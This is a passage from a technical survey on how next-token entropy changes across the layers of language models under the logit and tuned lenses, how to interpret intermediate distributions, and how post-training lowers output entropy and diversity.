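Another possible cause is that Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues by default normalise only the last layer's vector, so the last step of such a profile combines the layer's effect with a change of readout. This might also explain why entropy rises at the end for QwQ-32B, because a very long vector gives low entropy before normalisation, and normalisation shortens it. They suggest instead that QwQ-32B, as an early reasoning model, had less reinforcement learning than later ones.

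### Do Llama models start low or high?

Entropy starts low in Ali and colleagues' Llama profiles and high in those of Tan, Wang and colleagues. The final normalisation could produce this difference by itself if one readout applies it and the other doesn't. Suppose the vector in an early layer is short and gives three tokens raw logits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The entropy is 1.10 nats, almost the maximum for three tokens. If normalisation makes the vector 50 times as long, the logits become 10, 5 and 0, and the entropy drops to 0.04 nats. The two readouts should differ most in the early layers, where the vector tends to be short because few modules have added to the running total.

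But the readout is probably not the whole explanation, because Llama models also differ from one another under the logit lens. In an appendix, Ali and colleagues liken the profiles of larger Llama models to those of GPT models, which start high. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) also used a logit lens, on Llama 2 models, and found an early entropy of about 14 bits (9.7 nats), close to the maximum of about 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The results for larger Llama models may therefore not conflict, but it is still unclear why small ones start low after normalisation.

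Weight tying, the use of one matrix as both embedding and unembedding, may be part of the answer. The 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 tie their weights, unlike the 8B version of Llama 3. In a tied model, a token's embedding often has a larger product with its own row of the unembedding than with any other row. A normalised readout of the first layers could therefore put most of the probability on the token the model has just read, and low entropy there would only mean that the vector still resembles its input. Tying can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also ties its weights and starts with high entropy. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the input token mostly drops out of the top ranks after the first layer. Printing the top tokens of the first few layers of a small Llama model would quickly show whether the input token dominates there.

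Entropy across the layers also depends on the vector that enters the first layer. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) examines Coconut, a method that uses the model's last hidden vector as the next input instead of the embedding of a chosen token. In a fine-tuned 12-layer GPT-2, ordinary reasoning positions had high entropy in the early layers, which fell by layers 8 to 9. Coconut positions had low entropy in every layer, possibly because their input had already passed through the whole network and was in the format the unembedding reads. But in a two-layer model trained from scratch, Coconut positions had higher entropy than ordinary ones, so this explanation doesn't cover every case.

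Some studies also cut off the tail of the distribution, which mostly affects the early layers. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) applies the logit lens but keeps only the 256 most likely tokens at each layer and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The entropy of 256 tokens cannot exceed about 5.5 nats, so a nearly uniform distribution over 150,000 tokens, with a full entropy of about 11.9 nats, would be measured at about 5.5. This makes the fall in entropy from early to late layers look much smaller.

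### Tasks and output formats

Profiles also vary with the task. To see which layers carry this information, Ali and colleagues repeated their test with the three story tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, using only some of the layers:

| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First | 0.68 |
| Middle | 0.79 |
| Last | 0.77 |
| First, middle and last | 0.86 |
| All | 0.90 |

Entropy at the last layer, which can be computed from the model's output, separates the tasks fairly well, with a score of 0.77. Adding the intermediate layers raises the score to 0.90, so they contain information about the task that the output entropy lacks.

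The group's test with poems, scientific pieces and chat logs covered each of 150 topics in every format, so subject matter cannot explain the near-perfect scores. Wording is harder to rule out, because poems have line breaks and chat logs have speakers' names, and such tokens may have distinctive profiles. A high score means that profiles differ between formats, but not that the model follows a different overall procedure for each.

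### Entropy changes in attention and feed-forward modules

Tan, Wang and colleagues also compared the entropy of each module's raw output with that of its normalised input. In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, the feed-forward modules' outputs have higher entropy than their inputs in layers 1 to 6, about the same entropy in layers 7 to 26, and lower entropy in layers 27 to 36. The group interprets this as three phases: exploration, use of stored knowledge, and convergence on an answer.

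Llama models did not show these phases. Their feed-forward modules raised entropy slightly in almost every layer, and entropy fell only at the end. In two Llama-based models with additional pretraining, the last feed-forward increase came within a layer or two of the end, compared with layer 6 of 36 in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Llama's attention modules also raised entropy slightly. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, the feed-forward modules consistently lowered entropy, especially in the middle layers, where overall entropy fell most.

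Much of the Qwen3 pattern could come from the length of the module output vectors, because a longer vector has lower raw entropy. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) measured feed-forward outputs in 11 older models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families and found that they grew longer with depth and were longest in the final layers. If Qwen3-4B behaves the same way, its entropy changes would tend to go from positive to negative even if the outputs always favoured the same tokens.

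The cosine similarities measured by Tan, Wang and colleagues support the three phases without depending on vector length. In the Qwen models, the feed-forward output was roughly at right angles to the running total in the lower layers, pointed partly against it in the middle layers, and pointed partly along it in the upper layers. So the modules seem to play different roles at different depths. This does not show that the lower layers "explore", since a vector at right angles to the running total may contain new information without favouring many tokens.

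Cosine similarity also helps explain why the two readouts can disagree about late layers. An addition that points in exactly the same direction as the running total (a cosine similarity of 1) lowers the raw entropy but leaves the logit lens unchanged.

### Which tokens do the early layers favour?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) traced the top token through the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They applied the tuned lens to Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They first sorted each model's vocabulary by token frequency. The ten most frequent tokens, which include common punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "of", make up about a quarter of the text.

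At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, against about 33% at the output. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent were on top for about 10% of the passages in the early layers and roughly 40% at the output. The top token usually changed between layer 1 and the output, in about 80% of cases when the layer 1 token was one of the ten most frequent and almost every time when it was rarer.

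Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". In their account, early layers have gathered little context, so their best prediction is a common token such as "the", which later layers replace with one that fits. But the tuned lens could produce the same pattern itself, because its best output for a vector with little context is an average of many final distributions, in which common tokens rank highest. The result shows that an early layer determines little about the final token, and it could occur even if the model itself does not represent "the" as a candidate.

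With the logit lens, by contrast, rare tokens dominated the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to bad decoding. In GPT-2, about 98% of the vocabulary lies outside the thousand most frequent tokens, so picking tokens at random would nearly always produce a rare one. The logit lens also gave frequent tokens far too little probability on average in early layers, while the tuned lens's averages matched those of the final output.

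They also checked whether the tuned lens favours common tokens because they appear so often in its training data. For Pythia 6.9B, they trained a new lens in which "the" counted toward the loss only a thousandth as often as usual. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers, which is hard to explain if the lens had just learned how frequent each token is. However, training on words such as "a" may also have raised the probability of "the" if their rows in the unembedding are similar.

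Small changes between layers can add up to these large revisions. Ali and colleagues also found that the smallest set of tokens holding 60% of the probability changes little from one layer to the next. But if each layer kept 90% of the tokens in the previous layer's set, and dropped tokens never returned, only 12% of the original set would be left after 20 layers.

Intermediate layers can also favour tokens in a different language from the output. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, when the correct next token was Chinese, the intermediate layers first gave high probability to its English counterpart. Entropy was already low by then, and rose slightly as probability moved from the English word to the Chinese one. Splitting probability between two tokens raises entropy even if they mean the same thing, so the rise does not necessarily reflect new uncertainty about the meaning.

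### The order in which candidates appear

Two common measures describe when a layer-wise prediction arrives. One is the first layer at which the model's final choice is the top-ranked token. The other is the layer from which it stays top-ranked, which *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* calls the settling layer. If "Rome" is top-ranked at layer 5, loses that rank at layer 10 and regains it permanently at layer 25, the first measure is 5 and the second is 25. To compare models, the paper divides the settling layer by the number of the last layer, counting from zero. A token that settles at layer 28 of a 36-layer model has a settling depth of 28/35, or 0.8.

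By the first measure, Gupta and colleagues found that determiners such as "the" reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. The settling measure showed the same pattern. At layer 10, the top token was almost twice as likely to match the final token when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark.

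Some of this early success comes from the default prediction. A readout that always ranked "the" first in the early layers would be correct from layer 1 whenever the model's final prediction was "the". About 80% of the frequent tokens ranked first at layer 1 are later replaced, so an early correct "the" is weak evidence that the layer had computed that a determiner should follow.

Factual answers took more layers to become the top prediction. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models answered correctly and recorded the layer at which each token of the answer first ranked top. In Pythia 6.9B, single-token answers did so at about layer 15. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token did so at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Later tokens unsurprisingly needed fewer layers, since having "New York" in the text makes "City" much easier to predict.

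The gap between one-token answers and the first token of longer ones is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model must anticipate the rest of a long answer before starting it. But tokenisers tend to give common names a single token and split rare ones, so the longer answers may be less familiar to the model. The gap also disappeared on average when the models gave wrong answers, although the later tokens still emerged in earlier layers. Matching one-token and multi-token answers by how often the names occur would help distinguish between the two explanations.

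With multiple-choice questions, the valid options moved into the top ranks first, usually within the first half of the model. Pythia 6.9B's top prediction then kept switching between A, B, C and D, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On a sentiment task with the answers "positive" and "negative", "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

Gupta and colleagues checked this two-step pattern without the lens, by copying a hidden vector from a sentiment question into the same layer of a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they copied it at a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this switch happened close to the layer where all the valid options first ranked at the top under the tuned lens. In Llama 3 8B, the valid options reached the top under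 the lens later than the switch, partly because "neutral", which was not a valid answer, stayed near the top.

*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) found that the top token settles first, then the second-ranked token, then the third, and so on. Entropy can therefore keep changing in the layers after the top token is fixed.

The position of the relevant information in the prompt can also delay settling. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 questions and several documents, one of which contained the answer. The correct token first became the top prediction at a similar depth wherever that document was placed, but it took more layers to settle when the document was in the middle than at the beginning or end. GPT-2 is a small, old model that handles long texts badly, so the size of this effect may not carry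 over to current models.

### The four stages proposed in 2024

Lad and colleagues proposed that these changes follow a common sequence. They ran GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models on a million tokens of existing text and suggested four stages with blurred boundaries:

1. In the first layers, attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and the model combines pieces of words and names into larger units.
2. Up to about the midpoint, it builds up information about the context, with little visible progress towards the next token.
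3. In the second half, the layer-wise distributions move quickly towards the final one. This coincides with an increase in "prediction neurons", whose output raises the logits of a particular set of tokens. They are most numerous at about 85% of the model's depth.
4. In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the logits of particular tokens, outnumber them.

The evidence for the second stage depends most on which lens is used. Lad and colleagues measured progress by the entropy of the logit lens and its KL divergence from the final output, but the logit lens decodes early layers badly. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found function words at the top of the ranking by layer 5 and answer options moving there in the first half of the network. Some of the apparent standstill is therefore probably due to poor decoding. The evidence for the later stages is stronger because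 the lens is more accurate there and the neuron counts come from the model's weights rather than its layer-wise distributions. The negative feed-forward changes in Qwen3-4B also occur in this part of the network, starting about three quarters of the way through.

Entropy can also rise in the final layers, as it did in some Pythia models. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons can sharpen the distribution by removing competing tokens, or flatten it by lowering the top token's probability when it is too high.

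### How much probability goes to the final candidates?

A layer can have low entropy because it concentrates on tokens that later layers discard. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues therefore measured how much probability each layer gives to the tokens that end up on top. They call this top-$k$ coverage. If $C_k$ is the set of the $k$ most likely tokens at the last layer, the coverage at layer $\ell$ is

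$$r_k^\ell = \sum_{i \in C_k} p_\ell(i).$$

Suppose the final top two tokens are "Rome" and "a". If layer 20 gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, its top-2 coverage is 0.15, and the remaining 0.85 goes to other tokens.

The group plotted coverage for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version of Qwen3 trained for step-by-step reasoning, with $k$ between 1 and 16. Coverage was almost zero in the early layers and still close to zero about 12 layers from the end, then rose gradually. At the last layer, the top token usually had more than 90% of the probability and the top two had more than 99%. Some of this concentration may come from the sampling temperature. The group includes it when defining the distributions and normally sets it to 0.6, which turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.91 and 0.09.

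An earlier layer can have almost no coverage even if its 16 highest-ranked tokens are the same as the final layer's. The raw readout of a short vector is nearly uniform, and in a uniform distribution over 150,000 tokens any 16 tokens together have about 0.01% of the probability. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues did find higher coverage in the intermediate layers when they applied the final normalisation. Counting how many of the final top 16 tokens are also in a layer's own top 16 would remove the effect of vector length, because changing the length of a vector does not change the ranking of its tokens.

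## Does an intermediate distribution show what the model is considering?

Suppose the logit lens gives a distribution with an entropy of 6 nats at layer 20 of a 48-layer model, after the words "The capital of Italy is". About 400 equally likely tokens would have the same entropy. It is tempting to conclude that the model is still choosing among hundreds of continuations, but there are at least three possible explanations:

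- Indecision: the vector favours many continuations at once, such as "Rome", "a" and "located", and the later layers choose among them.
- Unexpressed information: the vector represents "Italy" and "capital city", but no layer has combined them into "Rome" yet.
- Decoder mismatch: the vector already represents "Rome", but in a format that the unembedding cannot decode properly.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same layer. To tell them apart, researchers can change the vector and observe the model's output. If "Rome" and "a" are competing candidates for the next token, strengthening "a" in the vector should make "a" a more likely output. If the vector holds unexpressed information, replacing "Italy" with "France" should change the answer to "Paris", even though neither country was a plausible next token. If the decoder is inaccurate, a better one should find "Rome" in the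 same vector, and erasing what it finds should make "Rome" a less likely output. The erasure test is needed because a trained decoder can learn to compute the answer itself.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a case in which the choice of decoder made a large difference. The prompt contained "the best of times", and the model had to continue with "worst". When the logit lens decoded what each part of the network added, everything before layer 9 looked like noise. With the tuned lens, a feed-forward unit in layer 3 already favoured "worst", and one in layer 5 decoded to "opposite". Decoder mismatch therefore explains part of the noise. "Opposite" is also an example of unexpressed information, because it was never going to be the next word.

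The early "worst" is harder to interpret because the phrase is famous and a tuned lens can skip ahead to the final answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also relays this criticism of the tuned lens.

Indecision is difficult to test because researchers rarely know which candidates a vector should contain. *The Illusion of Superposition?* avoids this problem by supplying the candidates. In one experiment, the inputs to the reasoning model QwQ-32B were equal blends of three tokens. By the middle layers, the representations had nearly collapsed to that of a single token on two sets of mathematics problems. The blended tokens were alternatives for the current token rather than the next one, but the result shows that a model does not necessarily continue to represent alternatives even when its input contains them in equal parts.

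### Expansion and pruning

Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as "expansion", in which the model adds candidates for the next token, and a fall as "pruning", in which it discards some. They define a layer's candidates as the smallest set of tokens that together have at least 60% of the probability (a "top-p" set, with p = 0.6). They support their interpretation with two checks.

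In one check, changes in entropy and changes in the number of candidates had rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.88. In the other, the overlap between the candidates of neighbouring layers was consistently high. Without that overlap, a larger set might be an entirely new one rather than an expanded version of the old one.

These checks show that entropy is a fair summary of the decoded distributions, but they cannot show that the decoded tokens are the model's candidates, because both checks use the same logit lens. Suppose the token labels of the unembedding were shuffled, so that the row for "Rome" belonged to "aardvark", and this scrambled decoder were used at every layer. Each distribution would contain the same probabilities, attached to different words. The entropies, candidate set sizes and overlaps would not change, so the scrambled decoder would pass both checks with the same scores.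 The real unembedding has the advantage of giving the model's actual output at the last layer, but neither check depends on that.

High overlap also results partly from the architecture. Because each layer only adds to a running total, almost any fixed decoder would give neighbouring layers similar top tokens. Where the distribution is nearly flat, chance alone produces a lot of overlap. In a uniform distribution over 128,000 tokens, it takes about 77,000 tokens to reach 60% of the probability, and two random sets of that size would share about 60% of their members. It is also hard to interpret a set that large as the tokens a model is considering.

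In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, logit-lens entropy rises with depth and then falls. This is consistent with the model expanding a set of candidate tokens and then pruning it, but also with a simpler account in which early layers move the vector away from the input token's embedding and later layers move it towards the output.

A check that does not depend on the decoder would have to measure the model's output. For example, researchers could take the tokens that enter the candidate set at an "expansion" layer, remove only that layer's contribution to those tokens, and run the rest of the network. If the layer really introduced new candidates, the model should become less likely to output them.

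### Skipping the layers where entropy changes most

Ali and colleagues did test how entropy changes affect the model's answers, though with a less precise intervention. They gave six Llama and Gemma models questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, and counted the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer. For each question, they skipped the layers with the largest rises in entropy, so that those layers added nothing to the running total. In separate tests, they skipped the layers with the largest falls or randomly chosen layers. They varied the share of skipped layers from 10% to 50%.

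In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping the layers with rises also reduced accuracy more than skipping those with falls. In the fourth, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, skipping the layers with falls reduced it more.

This experiment is better evidence than the two checks because it changes the network itself. But skipping a layer removes everything the layer does, including work that has nothing to do with candidates, and some layers are essential to everything that follows. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, removed attention and feed-forward modules one at a time from two Llama 3 models and Mixtral 8x7B. Most removals made little difference, but removing one of a few "cornerstone" modules, all near the start of the network, often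 reduced the model to random guessing. In Llama 3 8B, the cornerstones were both modules of the first layer and the feed-forward module of the second.

Other model families show a similar pattern. Belrose and colleagues skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn. Skipping the first layer raised perplexity sharply, while skipping any other barely affected it. Lad and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Pythia models made predictions with very high entropy when their first layer was removed. They regard this layer as an extension of the embedding. Without it, the later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

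In Ali and colleagues' Llama profiles, entropy starts low and climbs to a long plateau, so the largest rise is probably also near the start. If their method usually picked the first or second layer, we would expect a collapse from Zhang and colleagues' results, regardless of how that layer changed entropy. This is a conjecture because the two groups used different Llama models, but we could quickly check it against a list of the skipped layers.

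The random-skipping control shows that Llama models do not collapse whenever they lose a layer, but it does not control for the layer's position. Suppose a 16-layer model scores 50%, drops to 25% without its first layer, and still scores 50% without any one of the others. Skipping one layer at random gives an average score of about 48%. Skipping the first layer gives 25%, whether it was chosen because it has the largest rise in entropy or because it is nearest the input. Comparing layers where entropy rises with layers where it falls has a similar weakness, because entropy rises early and falls late in these Llama profiles.

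A better control would be to skip the layers that the method chose for a different question. The mix of depths would stay the same, but the choice of layers would no longer depend on the entropy changes for the question being tested. If accuracy fell just as far, the damage would be due to the layers' positions. Researchers could also keep the first few layers and check whether larger entropy rises still predict more damage among the rest.

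The reversal in Gemma 2 2B is hard to reconcile with either explanation. The base and instruction-tuned versions have the same architecture and presumably depend on the same early layers. Position could still explain the reversal if tuning changed a large rise in entropy at an essential layer into a large fall. Ali and colleagues leave open whether tuning is the cause.

### Does the model use what a lens decodes?

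*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the logit lens to transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. It notes that a high probability for some value shows that the hidden vector is aligned with that value in the model's own output format, but not that later computation uses it. This limit applies to every lens. To test whether later computation uses the value, researchers have to change the vector.

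Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens this way in 2023. They first found the direction in the hidden vector that most influenced the lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They measured a direction's influence by replacing the vector's component along it with the average over many texts and calculating how far the lens's distribution moved in KL divergence. They then erased the same directions from the model's own vectors and ran the remaining layers.

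At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that had more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. A second experiment, on Pythia 160M, replaced the vector's components along the ten most influential directions at each layer with those from another text chosen at random. The resulting changes in the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution agreed best in the later layers, and agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens throughout.

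The tuned lens therefore relies largely on features that the model also uses, which is good evidence against a severe decoder mismatch in these two small models. But the test does not distinguish indecision about the next token from information that the model represents but does not express. A representation of "Italy" would pass the test because it affects both the lens and the model's answer, even if "Italy" were not a candidate for the next token.

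More recent experiments suggest that much of what the earlier layers compute is unexpressed information. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics word problems. In one version, they skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those positions, except for a few layers at the very top, while skipping one in the first half had a much larger effect.

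But the second-half layers affected predictions overall about as much as the earlier ones. The logit lens predictions began to converge on the final distribution at roughly the depth where the effect on later positions faded. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, and the second half uses it to refine the prediction of the current token. On this account, a flat distribution in the first half mostly means that those layers are doing something other than choosing the next word. The main results come from only ten problems, though the group found similar patterns in other Llama and Qwen models.

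The most direct evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 paper in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens. The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure the components of a layer's vector along the two directions, exchange them, and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, gives the example of asking for the capital of the country that makes champagne, where "France" appears in neither the question nor the answer. On questions of this kind, swapping the unstated concept for another in the middle layers can change the model's answer.

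The review considers another possible explanation, that the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, so swapping the country partly swaps the city. If so, swapping the city directly should work at least as well, but it worked markedly less well in the relevant layers of Anthropic's model. The evidence is more mixed for Qwen 3.6 27B, where the reviewer found that the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. The reviewer also expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, because it relies on an average over many contexts and on single-token names for concepts.

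Anthropic's researchers describe the middle-layer contents as unspoken words that neither repeat the input nor predict the next token. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the top tokens in these layers included "halfway" and "done", and the readout shifted to the next token only in the last few layers. A next-token distribution decoded from the middle layers could easily be flat even if the model's final output put nearly all its probability on one number.

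Some information could not appear in a next-token distribution even if the decoder were perfect. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* studies models that read sequences from simple random processes. A belief state is a set of probabilities for the hidden condition of the process, given the tokens so far. Two belief states can imply the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for the tokens after it. The researchers changed the representation of this state at one layer and checked whether later layers and the output changed to match. As a control, they also shifted the state in a direction that left the next-token probabilities, and therefore their entropy, the same. This shift also had a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

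The claim that a model is undecided between answers has its best support in multiple-choice questions. In a copying experiment that did not use a lens, Gupta and colleagues showed that later-layer vectors carry a particular set of answer options with them. It is therefore reasonable to say that the model has narrowed its answer down to A, B, C or D by that point. The experiment does not show that tuned-lens probabilities of 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B reflect how close the model is to choosing each one.

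### A prediction under revision, or a belief?

A more modest claim is that each layer revises a draft of the next-token prediction. Barez and colleagues give an example in which this description seems natural. A 12-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B, and the logit lens shows C entering the top 20 at layer 6, then rising until it ranks first at the last layer. (They add that with more complex patterns, the distribution may stay flat until the last few layers.)

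Belrose and colleagues found broader support for this view, which they call iterative inference. The perplexity of the tuned lens fell from layer to layer. They also compared what each layer of Pythia 6.9B added to the running total with the gradient, the direction in which the prediction error would grow fastest. In every layer, the addition pointed at least slightly away from the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but this is far more than random vectors of that dimension would produce. At a cosine similarity of −0.05, only 0.25% of the addition's squared length lies along the gradient. The layers therefore reliably improve the prediction, but most of what they add could serve other purposes.

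Changing a model's middle layers also does surprisingly little harm. Lad and colleagues report that models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy when they deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, though the first layer was a major exception. Swapping did less harm than deleting. We would expect this if the layers made small, largely independent revisions to a shared draft. But it counts against the stronger claim about candidates. If the model usually gives the same answer without a given middle layer, any candidates that layer adds or removes seldom change the answer.

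If later layers revise an earlier prediction, harder predictions should need more revision. Belrose and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer. On all 11 tasks, the answers that settled later in training also tended to settle in later layers under the tuned lens, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two tasks. But settling in a later layer is a poor guide to whether the model is unsure. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) correlated late settling with wrong answers across several models and datasets. Nearly all the correlations were positive, but 80% of them were below 0.3.

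Belrose and colleagues warn against treating logit lens predictions as beliefs that the model updates as evidence comes in. Rational beliefs should not change in a predictable direction. Someone who knows they will later be more confident that it will rain should be more confident now. The logit lens is biased, so its predictions break this rule. Suppose it gives "the" an average probability of 1% at some layer, while the final output gives it 4%. A gambler who bet on "the" at that layer's odds would profit on average.

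The bias may belong to the decoder and not to the model, and the tuned lens does remove most of it. But an unbiased readout is not evidence of a belief either, because the tuned lens passes the gambler's test as a result of how researchers train it. If they trained one on vectors with no information about the text, it would ideally output the same average distribution every time, which would be perfectly unbiased with no belief behind it.

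*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, introduces the logit lens with a narrower question: what would the model predict if it had to stop at this layer? The lens answers this question because its formula gives the output of the network without the later layers. But nobody trained that shortened network, and its top choices often differ from those of the full network. In five of the six models in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, the top choice for more than half of the tokens settled only in the last quarter of the layers. In gpt-oss-20B, this was true of 85% of tokens.

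## What does post-training do to the entropy of the final output?

Post-training usually lowers the entropy of the final output distribution, which can be measured directly, without a lens. The size of the drop depends on the training stage, the data and the task. In reinforcement learning, it also depends on the number format the software uses to store log-probabilities.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

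Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared the branching factors of base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The branching factor is $e^{\bar H}$, where $\bar H$ is the mean entropy per token over a model's own answers. It measures the effective number of next tokens at a typical position. They sampled 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1. At each position they kept only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, then rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1. For example, the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.78, 0.22), and its entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.53 nats.

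The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times that of the post-trained models, a difference in entropy of 0.7 to 1.6 nats. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where it could be tenfold. In one case post-training lowered the branching factor from 12 to 1.2, which is a drop in entropy from about 2.5 nats to 0.2.

The gap can also be tiny. On science questions with step-by-step reasoning at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for the Instruct version, a difference of only 0.02 nats. But this measurement, made at a low temperature with the tail of unlikely tokens cut off, missed most of the difference between the models. When the temperature was raised to 1 and the tail was kept, accuracy on such questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base model, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for the Instruct model.

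Entropy also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, even in base models and even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang, Li and Holtzman replaced the opening of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue, entropy jumped and then fell again in both base and post-trained models. A fair comparison of the two kinds of model therefore has to match positions within the answer, because writing longer answers is enough to lower a model's average entropy.

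Some of the fall in entropy may come from the text the model is continuing rather than from the change in its weights. In another experiment, the base version of Llama 3 70B wrote answers, and whenever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly. Yang, Li and Holtzman conclude that post-training mostly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's predictions would also have low entropy. The experiment can't show how much of the fall this explains, partly because the smaller model supplied words only where the base model was uncertain.

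### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Few developers release the checkpoints between stages. The ones that exist give these changes:

| Models | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | RLVR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor on stories | −42.3% | −20.5% | | Yang, Li and Holtzman |
| OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor on stories | −14.9% | −25.6% | | Yang, Li and Holtzman |
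| RLHFlow/OpenRLHF | Branching factor on stories | 4.05 to 2.35 | 2.35 to 2.17 | | Yang, Li and Holtzman |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Diversity of meaning, % of base | −62 | −4 | +4 | *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Diversity of meaning, % of base | −38 | −23 | −5 | *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | Diversity of meaning, % of base | | | −7 | *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* |

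Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in output entropy in four of the five pipelines that include it. In the RLHFlow/OpenRLHF pipeline, a public set of checkpoints, it lowered entropy by 0.54 nats, and preference training lowered it by another 0.08 with either DPO or PPO. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers avoided part of this drop.

The Olmo 3 figures measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning, not token entropy. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* sampled 16 answers to each prompt, encoded them as vectors with a separate sentence-embedding model, and measured how far apart the vectors were. On story prompts, variety of meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the Think model, while variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A model could therefore keep a fairly high entropy per token and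 still tell much the same story every time.

Supervised fine-tuning can widen a model's output distribution as well as narrow it, so the training data seem to matter more than the training stage. Think's supervised fine-tuning used reasoning traces from only two teacher models and narrowed the distribution. The Instruct version started from that checkpoint, and further supervised fine-tuning on data from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

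Not all of the lost diversity was useful, since some of it consisted of wrong answers. When the study counted only correct answers, 38% of the fall in diversity remained on a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) gives a closer look at where the probability goes. It put 96 questions with one-word answers to each checkpoint, 20 times each, and compared the replies with those of 105 models. Entropy fell in step with conformity to the other models' answers. But the base models already leaned the same way. Out of about six common answers per question, they ranked the most common one first in 56% to 68% of cases, against 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning left that figure at 68% and raised the answer's share of the candidates' probability from 0.44 to 0.58. Much as with a lower temperature, the favourite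 stayed the same and its lead grew. (Part of the change is simpler: base models sometimes fail to answer the question at all.)

### How reinforcing one token changes entropy

All these stages raise some logits and lower others, and the softmax determines what that does to entropy. Suppose training raises the logit of token $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its probability rises by $\varepsilon p_k(1-p_k)$, and the probability of every other token $i$ falls by $\varepsilon p_i p_k$. Because these changes add up to zero, the change in entropy reduces to $-\sum_i \log p_i \, \Delta p_i$. Substituting the changes gives

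$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon \, p_k (\log p_k + H).$$

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability $p_k$ is above a threshold, and raises entropy if it is below. The threshold is $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy, or one divided by the effective number of tokens.

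In the "Rome" example from the first section, where the entropy is 0.80 nats, the threshold is about 0.45. Raising one logit by 0.1 has these effects:

| Token | Probability | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.7 | −0.031 |
| a | 0.2 | +0.016 |
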